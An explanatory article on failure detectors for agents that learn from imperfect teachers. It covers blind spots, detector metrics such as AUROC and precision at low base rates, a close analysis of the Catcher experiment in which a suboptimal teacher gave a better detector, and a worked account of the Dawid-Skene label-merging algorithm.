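# When imperfect teachers and overseers produce better failure detectors than ideal ones

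## What a failure detector is and how a teacher can be imperfect

A failure detector is a model that predicts where another system, the agent, will go wrong. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving program or a language model that writes code. The detector scores each situation, action or output by how likely the agent is to fail there, and a high enough score stops the agent or calls for help. Many detectors learn from a teacher, which is a person or program that performs the task, corrects the agent or judges what it did. In a few experiments, a flawed teacher produced a better detector than an ideal one did, contrary to what one would expect.

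### A car that cannot recognise ambulances

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a driving agent that learned in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, an ambulance looks to this agent exactly like a big white car, so it drives on when it should pull over. More practice would not fix this, because the agent sees the same "big white vehicle" in two situations that call for different actions. If it learned to pull over for ambulances, it would also pull over for every large white car. A detector has an easier job because it doesn't have to pick the right action, only mark the observation as one where the agent should ask somebody who can see the difference.

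Such an observation is called a blind spot. Let A(s, a) = 1 if action a is unacceptable in the real situation s, and 0 if it is acceptable. Let π(o) be the action that the agent takes on observation o. Then o is a blind spot if A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one situation s that the agent perceives as o. A single true report of an unacceptable action therefore proves that o is a blind spot, but fifty reports of acceptable actions can't rule it out, because an ambulance may not have come by yet.

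To find blind spots, either the agent or the teacher acts in the real world, and the teacher supplies a limited number of labels. One observation can receive contradictory labels, so a statistical step merges them into a single estimate. A classifier then extends these estimates to unlabelled observations, which works only if blind spots correlate with something the agent does perceive (it has no feature for "ambulance", but it has size and colour). The detector raises an alarm when an observation's score exceeds a threshold. The agent then asks the teacher what to do, does it, and returns to its own policy. In one of the two video games where Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this, a teacher that acted merely acceptably gave a better detector than one that always acted optimally, although they had expected to need the optimal teacher.

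Some detectors need no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) defines failure detection for robots as judging at every time step, from the run so far, whether the robot will fail if it continues. Agia sets the threshold from a small set of successful runs, though someone still has to decide which runs were successful.

### What the teacher supplies

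*Teaching is a Process* (2026), a study of how people teach robots, describes the teacher as a judge who approves or rejects what the robot did, a tutor who modifies the robot's attempt, or an example to copy. In machine learning, these kinds of teaching are called direct judgements, corrections and demonstrations, and they carry quite different information about failure.

A demonstration is a record of the teacher doing the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines it as independent of any particular attempt by the agent, and adds that researchers generally assume it to be optimal. A demonstration doesn't show whether the agent's own action would have been bad, so the detector's designers have to infer that by comparing what the agent would have done at each step with what the teacher did. If the actions match, the agent's was acceptable, provided the teacher's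 was. If they differ, the designers label the step a mismatch, which is weaker evidence because both actions may be fine, as when the teacher slows down behind a cyclist and the agent would have changed lanes.

When a teacher gives corrections, they act as an overseer who watches the agent and replaces unacceptable actions as they happen. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in their survey of robot learning, *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, contrast this with passive learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. Corrections are more informative for a detector because they label the agent's own actions in situations it actually reached, but they require the overseer to watch constantly.

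A direct judgement marks an action or a finished output as acceptable or not without offering a replacement, so a teacher can give it afterwards. In one variant of the blind-spot study, the teacher first demonstrated the task, then reviewed every mismatch and judged the agent's action. This removed the false mismatch labels, but the situations still came from the teacher's route rather than the agent's.

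None of these forms of feedback solves the ambulance problem. A teacher who labels perfectly will mark "drive on" as acceptable for the white car and unacceptable for the ambulance, so the agent will record contradictory labels for the same observation.

### Five kinds of imperfection

The word "imperfect" runs together at least five different faults, and the ideal teacher is a different one for each.

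Here, an ideal teacher is one that always takes the best action. The mildest fault is to act acceptably but not optimally. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated this by having the teacher choose at random among all actions whose value was within a set tolerance of the best. This fault affects only how the teacher performs the task, so the teacher may still judge the agent without error.

Random label errors are a separate kind of imperfection, where the ideal is a teacher whose labels are all true. These errors fall on good and bad actions without a pattern. An optimal demonstrator can still produce false labels if the labels come from comparing the agent's actions with the demonstrator's, because the comparison marks a failure whenever the agent would have done something different but harmless. These false labels are not random, because they are concentrated in situations that offer several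 good options.

A teacher can also be imperfect by being less able than the agent. The ideal teacher in this respect is at least as competent as the agent and would notice anything wrong. People give up this ideal when they use a weaker model to check the work of a stronger language model. But a teacher can be worse than the agent at some things and better at others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a teacher may have senses that complement the agent's, as a camera registers colour and a laser scanner registers shape. A person who recognises the ambulance could drive worse than the agent in every other respect and still be the right teacher for this blind spot.

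A teacher's leniency depends on where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable actions. In the blind-spot experiments, a strict teacher accepted only the best action, while a lenient one accepted most actions and objected only to severe mistakes. With all possible mistakes ranked by severity, the lenient line was at the 95th percentile in one game and the 70th in the other. An ideal teacher draws the line where the people who deploy the agent would, so a teacher can be too strict as well as too lenient. Comparing results across teachers can be misleading because moving the line changed which observations counted as blind spots, so detectors from strict and lenient teachers were tested on different targets.

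Finally, real overseers sometimes intervene late, because they look away or choose to wait. The ideal overseer sees every step and reacts to the first unacceptable action. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) model an overseer who adds up the agent's mistakes over a window of recent steps and takes over only when the sum passes a limit, which is low for an attentive overseer and high for a distracted one. Their human experts sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake coming but waited to see whether the agent would recover. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They stepped in when progress had stalled, although the robot's individual actions at those moments were hardly worse than at moments when nobody intervened. Their corrections were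 also further from optimal than human demonstrations were, so the same overseers acted both late and suboptimally, a combination that experiments varying one fault at a time leave out.

*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies another kind of imperfect teacher, one who chooses examples for a learner while holding wrong beliefs about that learner. Errors about the learner's starting beliefs raise its final error by a bounded factor, but an error about how fast it learns can, in the worst case, leave it no more accurate than random guessing. This theorem is about learners, not detectors, but it is a reason not to assume that every fault in a teacher does harm in proportion to its size.

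### Scoring a detector

Suppose an agent meets 1,000 situations and fails in 100 of them. The base rate, the true share of failures, is 10 per cent. Plain accuracy is of little use, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 900 times. Now take a detector that gives only three different scores:

| Score | Situations where the agent fails | Situations where it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 5 |
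| 0.5 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 810 |

At a threshold of 0.4, the detector raises 180 alarms, and 90 of them are right. It makes two kinds of error, 90 false alarms and 10 missed failures. Precision, the share of alarms that are right, is 0.50, and recall, the share of failures caught, is 0.90. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves 25 alarms, 20 of them right, so precision rises to 0.80, but the detector now misses 80 failures and recall drops to 0.20. The F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, or 2PR/(P + R), is 0.64 at the lower threshold and 0.32 at the higher.

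AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, compute it as the fraction of failed-successful pairs in the right order. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. With ties counted as half, the failure scores higher in 81,675 of them, so the AUROC is 0.91. A detector that ranks this well can still miss four failures in five at some thresholds. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a milder case in a simulated robot, where one monitor with an AUROC of 0.985 caught 84 per cent of the failures at its threshold.

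It is easy to choose a bad threshold. Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose theirs so that the share of alarms matches an estimated base rate. If the estimate in the example were 2.5 per cent instead of 10, that rule would allow 25 alarms and set the same threshold that misses 80 failures. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies a model that controls a robot from images and instructions, sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on a clean run. That rule holds only while later runs resemble the clean one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the same problem for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules. When ordinary traffic changes, the old threshold may no longer keep false alarms at the intended rate.

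Rare failures cause trouble even at a sensible threshold. Keep it at 0.4, so that the detector still catches 90 per cent of failures and still flags 10 per cent of successes, but let the agent improve until it fails in only 10 situations out of 1,000. There are now 9 right alarms and 99 false ones. Precision has fallen from 0.50 to 0.08, though recall and AUROC have not moved. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, give the general formula. With base rate b, recall R and a share f of successes that set off an alarm,

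precision = R·b / (R·b + f·(1 − b)).

Their own detector of failures in language-model agents has a recall (R) of 0.63 and a false-positive rate (f) of 0.10. Its precision would be 0.25 if 5 per cent of runs failed and 0.06 if 1 per cent did.

A high base rate of failure makes a detector look better than it is. In one test set, 596 of 660 runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have an F1-score of 0.95. A language model used as a judge labelled 99 per cent of those runs as failures, and its AUROC was 0.43, no better than chance.

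AUROC can also overstate how useful a detector is. Shi and Assunção examined predictors that read a coding agent's unfinished run and forecast whether it will fail, and these reached an AUROC of about 0.62. A score that ignored the run and used only how often other models failed the same task reached 0.92. AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful runs, and more than 99 per cent of these pairs came from different tasks, so knowing which tasks are hard was enough to score well. That score cannot tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

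### Better detector, better agent, safer deployment

A better detector separates failures from successes more accurately. A better agent performs the task better after training on the teacher's data. Whether a deployment is safer depends on how the agent, the detector and the response to alarms work together. Evidence of a better detector, a better agent or a safer deployment is not evidence of the other two, and one can improve while another gets worse.

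Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on equal amounts of correction data and obtained an average reward of 4,165 when the overseer reacted quickly and 3,343 when it reacted late. Late overseers made worse agents, but the experiment does not show whether the same late data would make a worse failure detector, since a late overseer also allows more of each failure to be recorded.

The gap between detection and deployment can be large. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted the failures of language-model agents with an AUROC of 0.94, and used its alarms to undo the agent's last step or to add a warning. On a question-answering test one agent's success rate fell from 64 per cent to 38 when alarms undid its steps. An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also derail one that was going to succeed.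 If p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failing runs that the interruptions rescue and d the share of successful runs that they derail, the success rate changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Interruption therefore helps only when p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot on a simulated household, r was about 12 per cent and d about 56 per cent, so the failure rate had to exceed 82 per cent for interruption to help. The agent failed 89 per cent of the time, so the critic helped a little. With the same r and d, an agent that failed half the time would have done worse with the critic than without it.

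Shi and Assunção propose judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers repairs the failure. A second attempt can repair a bad run, but it doesn't help if the task is beyond the agent. In that case, the useful response is to stop or ask a person.

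## The experiment in which a suboptimal teacher gave the better detector

The blind-spot study has a similar gap between detection and deployment. A suboptimal teacher gave a much better detector than an optimal one, but the agent that used the better detector did worse. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) had already tested the method on the same games with the same kind of simulated teacher, but its demonstrator always played optimally. The 2020 article keeps those experiments and adds one in which the teacher, the agent or both are suboptimal.

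### Catcher and the bad fruit

The new experiment uses Catcher, a simple video game. A fruit drops straight down at constant speed from a random point at the top of the screen, and the player slides a paddle left or right along the bottom or keeps it still. The agent's observation o consists of the paddle's horizontal position, x_p, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, x_f and y_f. The agent trains in a simulator where all fruits are good and the reward is W − |x_p − x_f|, where W is the width of the screen, so it learns to get under the fruit.

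A second version of the game represents the real world. Its left half is identical to the simulator. On the right half, each fruit is good with probability p and bad with probability 1 − p. The reward for a bad fruit is |x_p − x_f|, so the player should move away, and being exactly underneath incurs a penalty of 100. On a screen 20 columns wide, a paddle three columns from a fruit would earn 17 if the fruit is good and 3 if it is bad. A paddle directly underneath would earn 20 if the fruit is good and lose 100 if it is bad.

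The agent has no input for the type of fruit, so a good and a bad fruit in the same place give it the same observation, as with the white car and the ambulance. More practice would not help it tell the two fruits apart.

The definition of a blind spot is easy to apply here. A real situation is an observation plus a type of fruit, so o is a blind spot if

A((o, good), π(o)) = 1 or A((o, bad), π(o)) = 1.

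The agent already handles good fruits correctly, so in practice only the second condition matters. The blind spots are the observations with the fruit on the right half where the agent's next move would be unacceptable if the fruit were bad.

### A teacher that avoids only the worst moves

The teacher is a program that sees the type of fruit. To build it, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a separate player on the real-world version until they had the optimal value Q(s, a) of every move in every situation, meaning the total reward a player can expect after making move a in situation s and playing optimally from then on. If a* is the best move, the cost of making a different one is

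ΔQ(s, a) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a).

A move is acceptable if its cost is below a cutoff δ, which they set at a chosen percentile of all these costs.

The optimal teacher always plays a*. The suboptimal teacher picks at random from the acceptable moves, so it never makes a dangerous one.

How badly such a teacher plays depends on δ. If only the best move counted as acceptable, the two teachers would be identical, so the experiment only makes sense with a lenient cutoff. That cutoff was probably the 95th percentile, which the article uses as the lenient cutoff for Catcher elsewhere, because the optimal teacher's F1-scores in this experiment (0.13 and 0.26) are close to those reported for optimal demonstrations under the lenient cutoff (0.21 and 0.27) and far from those under the strict one (0.49 and 0.48). At the 95th percentile, only about one suboptimal move in twenty counts as unacceptable. In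 most situations the teacher would then be choosing at random between left, right and still, which is worse play than the word "suboptimal" suggests.

Both teachers supplied only demonstrations, so the detector had to learn from labels showing whether the agent's move matched the teacher's. When all three moves are harmless, a teacher that picks one at random will differ from the agent two times in three, and each of those mismatches falsely marks a harmless move as a mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected this extra noise, but they also thought that more varied labels might carry more information.

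The rest of the method was the same for both teachers. The label-merging algorithm sorts observations into safe ones and blind spots based on the mix of labels each received. It also estimates the base rate of blind spots, which determines the threshold. The classifier is a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

### A much better ranking

The agent also came in two versions, one that played the simulator optimally and one whose training stopped early. These are the results for all four combinations, with a budget of 50,000 labels:

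| Teacher | Agent | Label-sorting accuracy | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward in deployment | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 0.477 | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Suboptimal | Optimal | 0.929 | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 0.944 | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9.0% |

Label-sorting accuracy measures how well the algorithm separated safe observations from blind spots. "Seen" observations appeared in the demonstrations, while "unseen" ones test whether the detector generalises.

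With an optimal agent and an optimal teacher, the algorithm classified fewer than half of the observations correctly, compared with 93 per cent with the suboptimal teacher. Accuracy alone is weak evidence because blind spots are rare, but the F1-score on seen observations also rose, from 0.134 to 0.628. The F1-score on unseen observations rose less, from 0.258 to 0.396, and is the relevant measure if the detector has to work in places where the teacher has never been.

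The threshold was badly placed, which affects F1-scores but not AUROC. AUROC rose from 0.6, little better than chance, to 0.96.

Part of this jump reflects how badly the optimal demonstrations worked. Optimal moves can provide good labels when they are collected differently. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues placed the optimal teacher in randomly chosen situations instead of letting it play, the F1-scores were above 0.8 even under the lenient cutoff. So the suboptimal teacher beat a weak baseline, although it is the one most people would have picked, since expert demonstrations are what people usually collect.

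The F1-scores in the table are not strictly comparable, either, because the seen observations are those on the teacher's own route, and a teacher that plays perfectly takes a different route from one that drifts. The table also has no error bars, although the researchers averaged 25 runs and plotted standard errors for an earlier comparison in the same article. Small differences between rows may be due to chance, but a rise in AUROC from 0.6 to 0.96 is hard to explain that way.

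A more serious limitation is the number of labels. With few labels, the algorithm sorted the suboptimal teacher's labels less accurately than the optimal teacher's, because safe observations and blind spots did not yet have recognisably different mixes of labels. The suboptimal teacher pulled ahead only as the number of labels grew. Fifty thousand labels is a lot for a game described by three numbers, and it is 200 times the 250 demonstration labels that the agent starts with in another experiment in the article. A simulated teacher can produce any number of labels, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues expect smaller samples from real teachers, and the optimal teacher did better with small samples.

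### Why the better detector earned less

In deployment, where the agent asks for the optimal move at every alarm, the suboptimal teacher's agent did worse despite having the better detector. It scored −9.7 and asked for help 15.4 per cent of the time, while the other agent scored 44.9 and asked 28.8 per cent of the time.

This happened because the sorting algorithm underestimated the base rate of blind spots when it used the suboptimal teacher's labels. The threshold was therefore very high, and the agent went ahead without asking in many of the places where it needed help. As the data budget grew, the algorithm became more certain about how to classify observations, but its estimate of the base rate stayed too low, and the reward fell.

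With the optimal teacher, the algorithm made the opposite error and mistook many safe observations for blind spots. This lowered the threshold, so the agent asked for help often. Many of its requests were unnecessary, but they did no harm, because the agent got an optimal move each time and there was no penalty for asking. A missed failure, however, could lose it 100 points. Under these rewards, an agent that asked at every step would score highest without needing a detector.

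Flappy Bird, the second game in the article, gives an idea of how much false labels can help. The player steers a bird between pipes and can't see what they are made of. The bird should fly low at copper pipes, where flying high loses 100 points, and high at steel ones. Under the lenient cutoff, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 12.7. After ordinary optimal demonstrations, which included false mismatch labels, the agent asked 23 per cent of the time and scored −186. When the teacher reviewed the mismatches, which removed the false labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the agent asked only 5 per cent of the time and scored −373, which is worse than never asking.

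The review had correctly removed the false labels from the early part of the teacher's route, where the bird flies low towards the gap. Those labels had kept the agent on the route by making it ask for help. Without them, it flew high, as it had learned to in the simulator, and ended up in places that no demonstration had covered. Something similar happened in Catcher, where the review also lowered the F1-score on seen observations from 0.209 to 0.084.

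So the reward in these experiments depends heavily on how cautious the agent is, and a detector can make the agent cautious by being wrong. The reward is still relevant. If a missed failure means a crash and a request for help takes a second of somebody's time, the worse detector in Catcher was the right one to deploy, at least at the thresholds the method set.

### Correcting the base rate

To test whether the threshold had caused the drop in reward, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set both detectors' thresholds from the true base rate. In this comparison, the fairest in the study, the agent that had learned from suboptimal demonstrations now earned much more than the one that had learned from optimal demonstrations. Since both detectors used the same base rate, neither could gain much by raising more alarms, so the difference came mainly from where the alarms fell. The result also rules out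 the idea that the reward had dropped because suboptimal demonstrations are useless for deployment.

The researchers point out that nobody could do this outside a simulation, because an agent that knew the true base rate would already know how many blind spots it had. So they had the agent spend 33 per cent of its budget on optimal demonstrations, which it used only to estimate the base rate, and the other 67 per cent on suboptimal demonstrations, which it used to sort the observations and train the classifier. With a budget of 50,000 labels, that would be 16,500 from optimal demonstrations and 33,500 from suboptimal ones. In deployment this agent did much better than one that used only suboptimal demonstrations.

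The suboptimal demonstrations are good for ranking, but the optimal ones don't measure the base rate well. The estimate from the optimal demonstrations is too high, because so many safe observations look like blind spots. The mixture replaces an error that makes the agent ask too rarely with one that makes it ask too often, which helps in a game where asking carries no penalty. If each request carried a penalty, the advantage would shrink, and a large enough penalty would eliminate it.

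A simpler way to get the same caution may be to choose a threshold that produces more alarms, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention as an option where mistakes are worse than requests. Lowering the threshold of a detector with an AUROC of 0.96 should catch many more blind spots for relatively few extra false alarms. The article doesn't compare this option with the mixture, so it is unclear whether the optimal demonstrations contribute anything besides caution.

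The mixture also needs a teacher that can play perfectly a third of the time and carelessly the rest. A program can do this easily. A person who can do the task well can presumably do it less well on request, but would be unlikely to choose at random among all the harmless moves.

### When the agent is suboptimal too

The lower half of the table covers an agent with too little training in the simulator. Such an agent has harmless but suboptimal habits. Where it always makes a second-best move and the optimal teacher always makes the best one, every label is a mismatch, and the sorting algorithm can't recognise the observation as safe. Accuracy dropped to 0.388. The estimated base rate went up, the threshold came down, and the agent asked for help just over half the time, which earned it the highest reward in the table. Its F1-scores also rose because the detector raised more alarms, although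 the labels were no better.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that performance was better when both the teacher and the agent were suboptimal than when only one was. In their table, only label-sorting accuracy supports this. It was 0.944 when both were suboptimal, compared with 0.929 when only the teacher was and 0.388 when only the agent was. The F1-score on unseen observations was 0.295 when both were suboptimal, lower than when only one was (0.396 and 0.332). The F1-score on seen observations and the reward both fell between their values in the two conditions where only one was suboptimal.

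Their explanation doesn't fit the numbers either. They attribute the improvement partly to a higher estimated base rate, which makes the agent conservative, so it asks for help much more often. That describes the suboptimal agent with the optimal teacher, which asked 51.2 per cent of the time. With the suboptimal teacher, it asked 9.0 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of the four.

In the abstract, Ramakrishnan and colleagues claim more loosely that relaxing the two optimality assumptions "helped our models to perform better". If they mean better than in the original setting, where both assumptions held, this is true of the detector but not of the reward. The detector's accuracy and both F1-scores were higher, though the F1-score on unseen observations rose only from 0.258 to 0.295. The reward fell from 44.9 to 17.7.

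Some of the rise in reward between the two agents, from −9.7 to 17.7, may have nothing to do with the detector. An agent that plays the simulator optimally heads straight for every fruit, including the bad ones. A poorly trained agent sometimes stands still or wanders off, which is the better move under a bad fruit, so it would earn more than the optimal agent even if neither ever asked for help.

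The bottom two rows also test the suboptimal teacher a second time, with mixed results. With the poorly trained agent, replacing the optimal teacher with the suboptimal one raised accuracy from 0.388 to 0.944 and the F1-score on seen observations from 0.333 to 0.481, but lowered the F1-score on unseen observations from 0.332 to 0.295. This drop is small and could be due to chance, or again to the high threshold, given how rarely this agent asked for help. An AUROC for each of these two detectors would help to explain the drop, but the article gives ROC curves only for the comparison between teachers with an optimal agent. The evidence that a suboptimal teacher helps a detector generalise therefore comes from only one of the two agents.

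### One game and no replication

All these results come from Catcher. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used Flappy Bird elsewhere in the study, but not to compare optimal with suboptimal teachers. Catcher is also unusual because half of its world is an exact copy of the simulator. In that half, an optimal teacher and an optimal agent never disagree, which affects the pattern of labels.

The method also relies on seeing the same observation many times. That is easy with three numbers and 50,000 labels, but a robot with a camera will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice, so there would be no mix of labels to examine. The researchers suggest grouping similar observations first, and leave this and tests on real people to future work.

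The simulated teacher is imperfect in a very limited way. It always sees the true situation and never makes an unacceptable move, so any agent move that matches the teacher's must be acceptable. If the teacher sometimes failed to notice a bad fruit and moved underneath it, the agent would have made the same move. The method would then record a match, giving the detector evidence of safety in a situation where the agent fails. The experiment included no teacher like that. It shows that a teacher can play carelessly and still produce good labels if it never makes the mistakes the detector is supposed to find.

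Nobody appears to have replicated the result, in Catcher or elsewhere. The closest related test is an earlier one by the same group. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) simulated a human helper who has blind spots and also makes random errors. In their driving game, the agent has never encountered an ambulance and the human handles trucks badly. The method trains one detector for the agent's blind spots and another for the human's, and at every step it gives control to the agent or the human, whichever is less likely to be in a blind spot.

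That method handles disagreements more selectively than the one in Catcher. If the human and the agent would act differently in a demonstration, it counts this against the agent only when a feature the agent has been ignoring, such as a nearby ambulance, is present. Otherwise it attributes the disagreement to human error. Even so, the reward fell as the human made more random errors, although less than under the other ways of sharing or assigning control. This is not strong evidence against the Catcher result, because the human does part of the driving and more errors would lower the reward even if both detectors were perfect.

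Noise made blind spots harder to identify in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021), which tried to infer from a player's demonstrations what that player could not see. The player was a simulated agent that couldn't tell red from green. When it acted with a noise level of 30 per cent, a model that didn't account for noise attributed the stray moves to additional blind spots. Adding a noise term made the estimates more accurate. However, this noise was in the agent's behaviour, not a teacher's.

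The more recent *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) added false alarms to the feedback itself. A language model played five small grid games and received a warning whenever it did something dangerous, along with false warnings at rates of up to 50 per cent. In two of the games, the final reward stayed the same whatever the rate of false warnings. In a third, where the player has to avoid pushing boxes into positions they can't be moved out of, the reward dropped from 43 to 35 once the rate reached 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that even a low rate of false warnings can confuse an agent about which of its moves was dangerous. The experiment measured how well the agent played, not how well anything predicted its failures.

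## Why noisier labels can be easier to sort

In Catcher, the suboptimal teacher produced more false mismatch labels than the optimal one, but the algorithm that merges the labels separated safe observations from blind spots far more accurately with the suboptimal teacher's labels. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, this happened because the algorithm sorts observations into two groups with different mixes of labels, but the optimal teacher's labels formed three.

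### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Dawid and Skene published the algorithm in 1979, and it is now common in crowdsourcing, where several annotators label the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It estimates the right answers and the annotators' error rates at the same time. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) reviews the general version, in which each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each label to items of each true class. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single matrix, as if one annotator had supplied every label.

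Each observation i has a hidden class j, either safe or blind spot. The input is n_im, the number of labels of kind m (match or mismatch) that observation i received. The algorithm estimates three quantities:

- L_ij is the probability that observation i belongs to class j.
- α_j is the share of observations in class j. For blind spots, this is the estimated base rate.
- Ψ_jm is the probability that a label is of kind m if the observation belongs to class j. These probabilities make up the confusion matrix.

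At the start, the probability that an observation is a blind spot is simply its share of mismatches, so 6 mismatches out of 20 labels give a probability of 0.3. Two updates then alternate. The first re-estimates the class shares and the confusion matrix from the current probabilities. With N observations, and n_i labels in total for observation i,

α_j = Σ_i L_ij / N

Ψ_jm = (Σ_i L_ij · n_im) / (Σ_i L_ij · n_i).

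An observation with a 0.3 probability of being a blind spot contributes 30 per cent of its labels to the mismatch rate of blind spots and 70 per cent to that of safe observations. The second update uses Bayes' rule to recompute the probabilities from the new shares and rates:

L_ij = α_j · Π_m (Ψ_jm)^n_im / Σ_q [α_q · Π_m (Ψ_qm)^n_im].

The numerator is the share of class j times the probability that an observation of that class would get these labels. The denominator is the sum of this product over both classes. The updates repeat until the numbers stop changing.

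When the labels are direct judgements of the agent's moves, a safe observation can never receive an "unacceptable" label, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues fix that entry of the matrix at zero. They can't do this with mismatch labels, because observations in either class can receive either label.

The method assumes that a label depends on an item only through the item's true class (*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). In Catcher, this means all safe observations should have the same mismatch rate.

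### Two kinds of safe observation

An optimal teacher's labels don't cleanly separate safe observations from blind spots. On the left half of the screen, where the game is identical to the simulator, the teacher and the agent always make the same move, so there are no mismatches. On the right half, the agent's move in some safe observations is harmless but not always the best one, so these observations get some matches and some mismatches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that the algorithm separated the observations without mismatches from all the others, which grouped these safe observations with the blind spots.

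A suboptimal teacher also disagrees with the agent on the left half, because it often picks a different harmless move. This increases the number of mismatches but makes the safe observations alike, so the line can separate them from the blind spots.

The rules of the game give a rough idea of the rates. Suppose that a fruit on the right half is good with probability p, and that the teacher meets good and bad fruits in that proportion at every observation. The agent always aims for the fruit. An optimal teacher does the same if the fruit is good and the opposite if it is bad, so the mismatch rate is about 1 − p anywhere on the right half, even where the paddle is too far from the fruit for the agent's move to matter. A suboptimal teacher choosing among three harmless moves differs from the agent two times in three on either half. In a blind spot, it never makes the agent's move when the fruit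 is bad, so the rate rises to 2p/3 + (1 − p), which equals 1 − p/3. With p = 0.5, the rates would be:

| Observation | Optimal teacher | Suboptimal teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, left half | 0 | 0.67 |
| Safe, right half | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Blind spot | 0.50 | 0.83 |

This also fits the finding that the algorithm sorted the poorly trained agent's observations just as well when the teacher was suboptimal. A teacher that chooses at random matches every harmless move equally often, so the agent's preference among those moves makes no difference.

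### A worked example

An invented example that is more favorable to the optimal teacher shows how the line between safe observations and blind spots ends up in the wrong place. It has 1,000 observations, 100 of them blind spots, and each observation has 20 labels. With the optimal teacher, the mismatch rate is 0 for 500 safe observations, 0.3 for the other 400 safe ones, and 0.5 for the blind spots.

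A two-class model fits these data best by putting the 500 observations without mismatches in one class and the remaining 500, with an average rate of 0.34, in the second. An observation with 6 mismatches starts with a blind-spot probability of 0.30, which rises to 0.55 after one round of updates and to about 0.98 after two. The estimated base rate starts at 17 per cent, rises to 30, 40 and then 47, and settles near 50, five times the true rate.

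The algorithm now flags all 100 blind spots and nearly all of the 400 safe observations whose rate is 0.3, since the chance of 20 matches in a row at that rate is less than one in a thousand. Precision is about 20 per cent and accuracy about 60 per cent. More labels would not help, because they would only make it more certain that those 400 observations differ from the other 500 safe ones.

The labels contain enough information for a better sort. Ranking the observations by their number of mismatches would give an AUROC above 0.95. The two-class sort gives 0.78 because it treats the blind spots and the 400 safe observations the same.

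In the example with the suboptimal teacher, all 900 safe observations have a mismatch rate of 0.6 and the 100 blind spots have a rate of 0.9, so there are now two classes to separate. Once the algorithm has found the right rates and shares, it gives an observation with 16 mismatches a 0.22 probability of being a blind spot and one with 17 a probability of 0.63, so it flags observations with 17 or more. It catches 87 of the 100 blind spots and raises 14 false alarms. Precision is about 86 per cent, recall about 87 per cent and accuracy 97 per cent, even though most of the labels on safe observations are false.

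A simple majority vote would flag three-quarters of the safe observations here, because most of their labels are mismatches. Majority voting needs both error rates to be below one half, as Zhang and Martinez (2025) point out in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, a study of repeated judgements by language models. The two-class model needs only the sum of the two rates to be below one. In the example, the rates are 0.6 for safe observations and 0.1 for blind spots, which add up to 0.7.

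In the Catcher experiment, the estimated base rate was too low. The example doesn't reproduce this, since its 101 alarms are very close to the true number of blind spots. One possible reason for the difference is that mismatch rates vary among real blind spots, so those with low rates end up in the safe class.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose each observation gets 3 labels instead of 20. With the suboptimal teacher, even an observation with three mismatches out of three has a blind-spot probability of only 0.27, because safe observations are nine times as common and often produce the same result. The algorithm flags nothing, because it needs at least six labels, all of them mismatches, to flag an observation. With the optimal teacher and 3 labels, the same faulty line as before would still catch almost nine blind spots in ten, at a precision of 25 per cent. This agrees with the experiment,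 where the suboptimal teacher outperformed the optimal one only with a large budget.

Twenty labels may not be enough either. If the suboptimal teacher's rates are 0.67 and 0.83, as the rules of Catcher suggest for p = 0.5, the best cutoff for 20 labels catches only a third of the blind spots.

No algorithm can recover m classes from fewer than 2m − 1 labels per observation, so two classes need at least three labels and three classes need at least five. A model with m classes has 2m − 1 unknowns, made up of m mismatch rates and m − 1 independent class shares. With n labels per observation, the number of mismatches can take n + 1 values, and the frequencies of these values provide n independent numbers, so n must be at least 2m − 1. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) gives this counting argument, and *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 proof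 that 2m − 1 labels are also sufficient.

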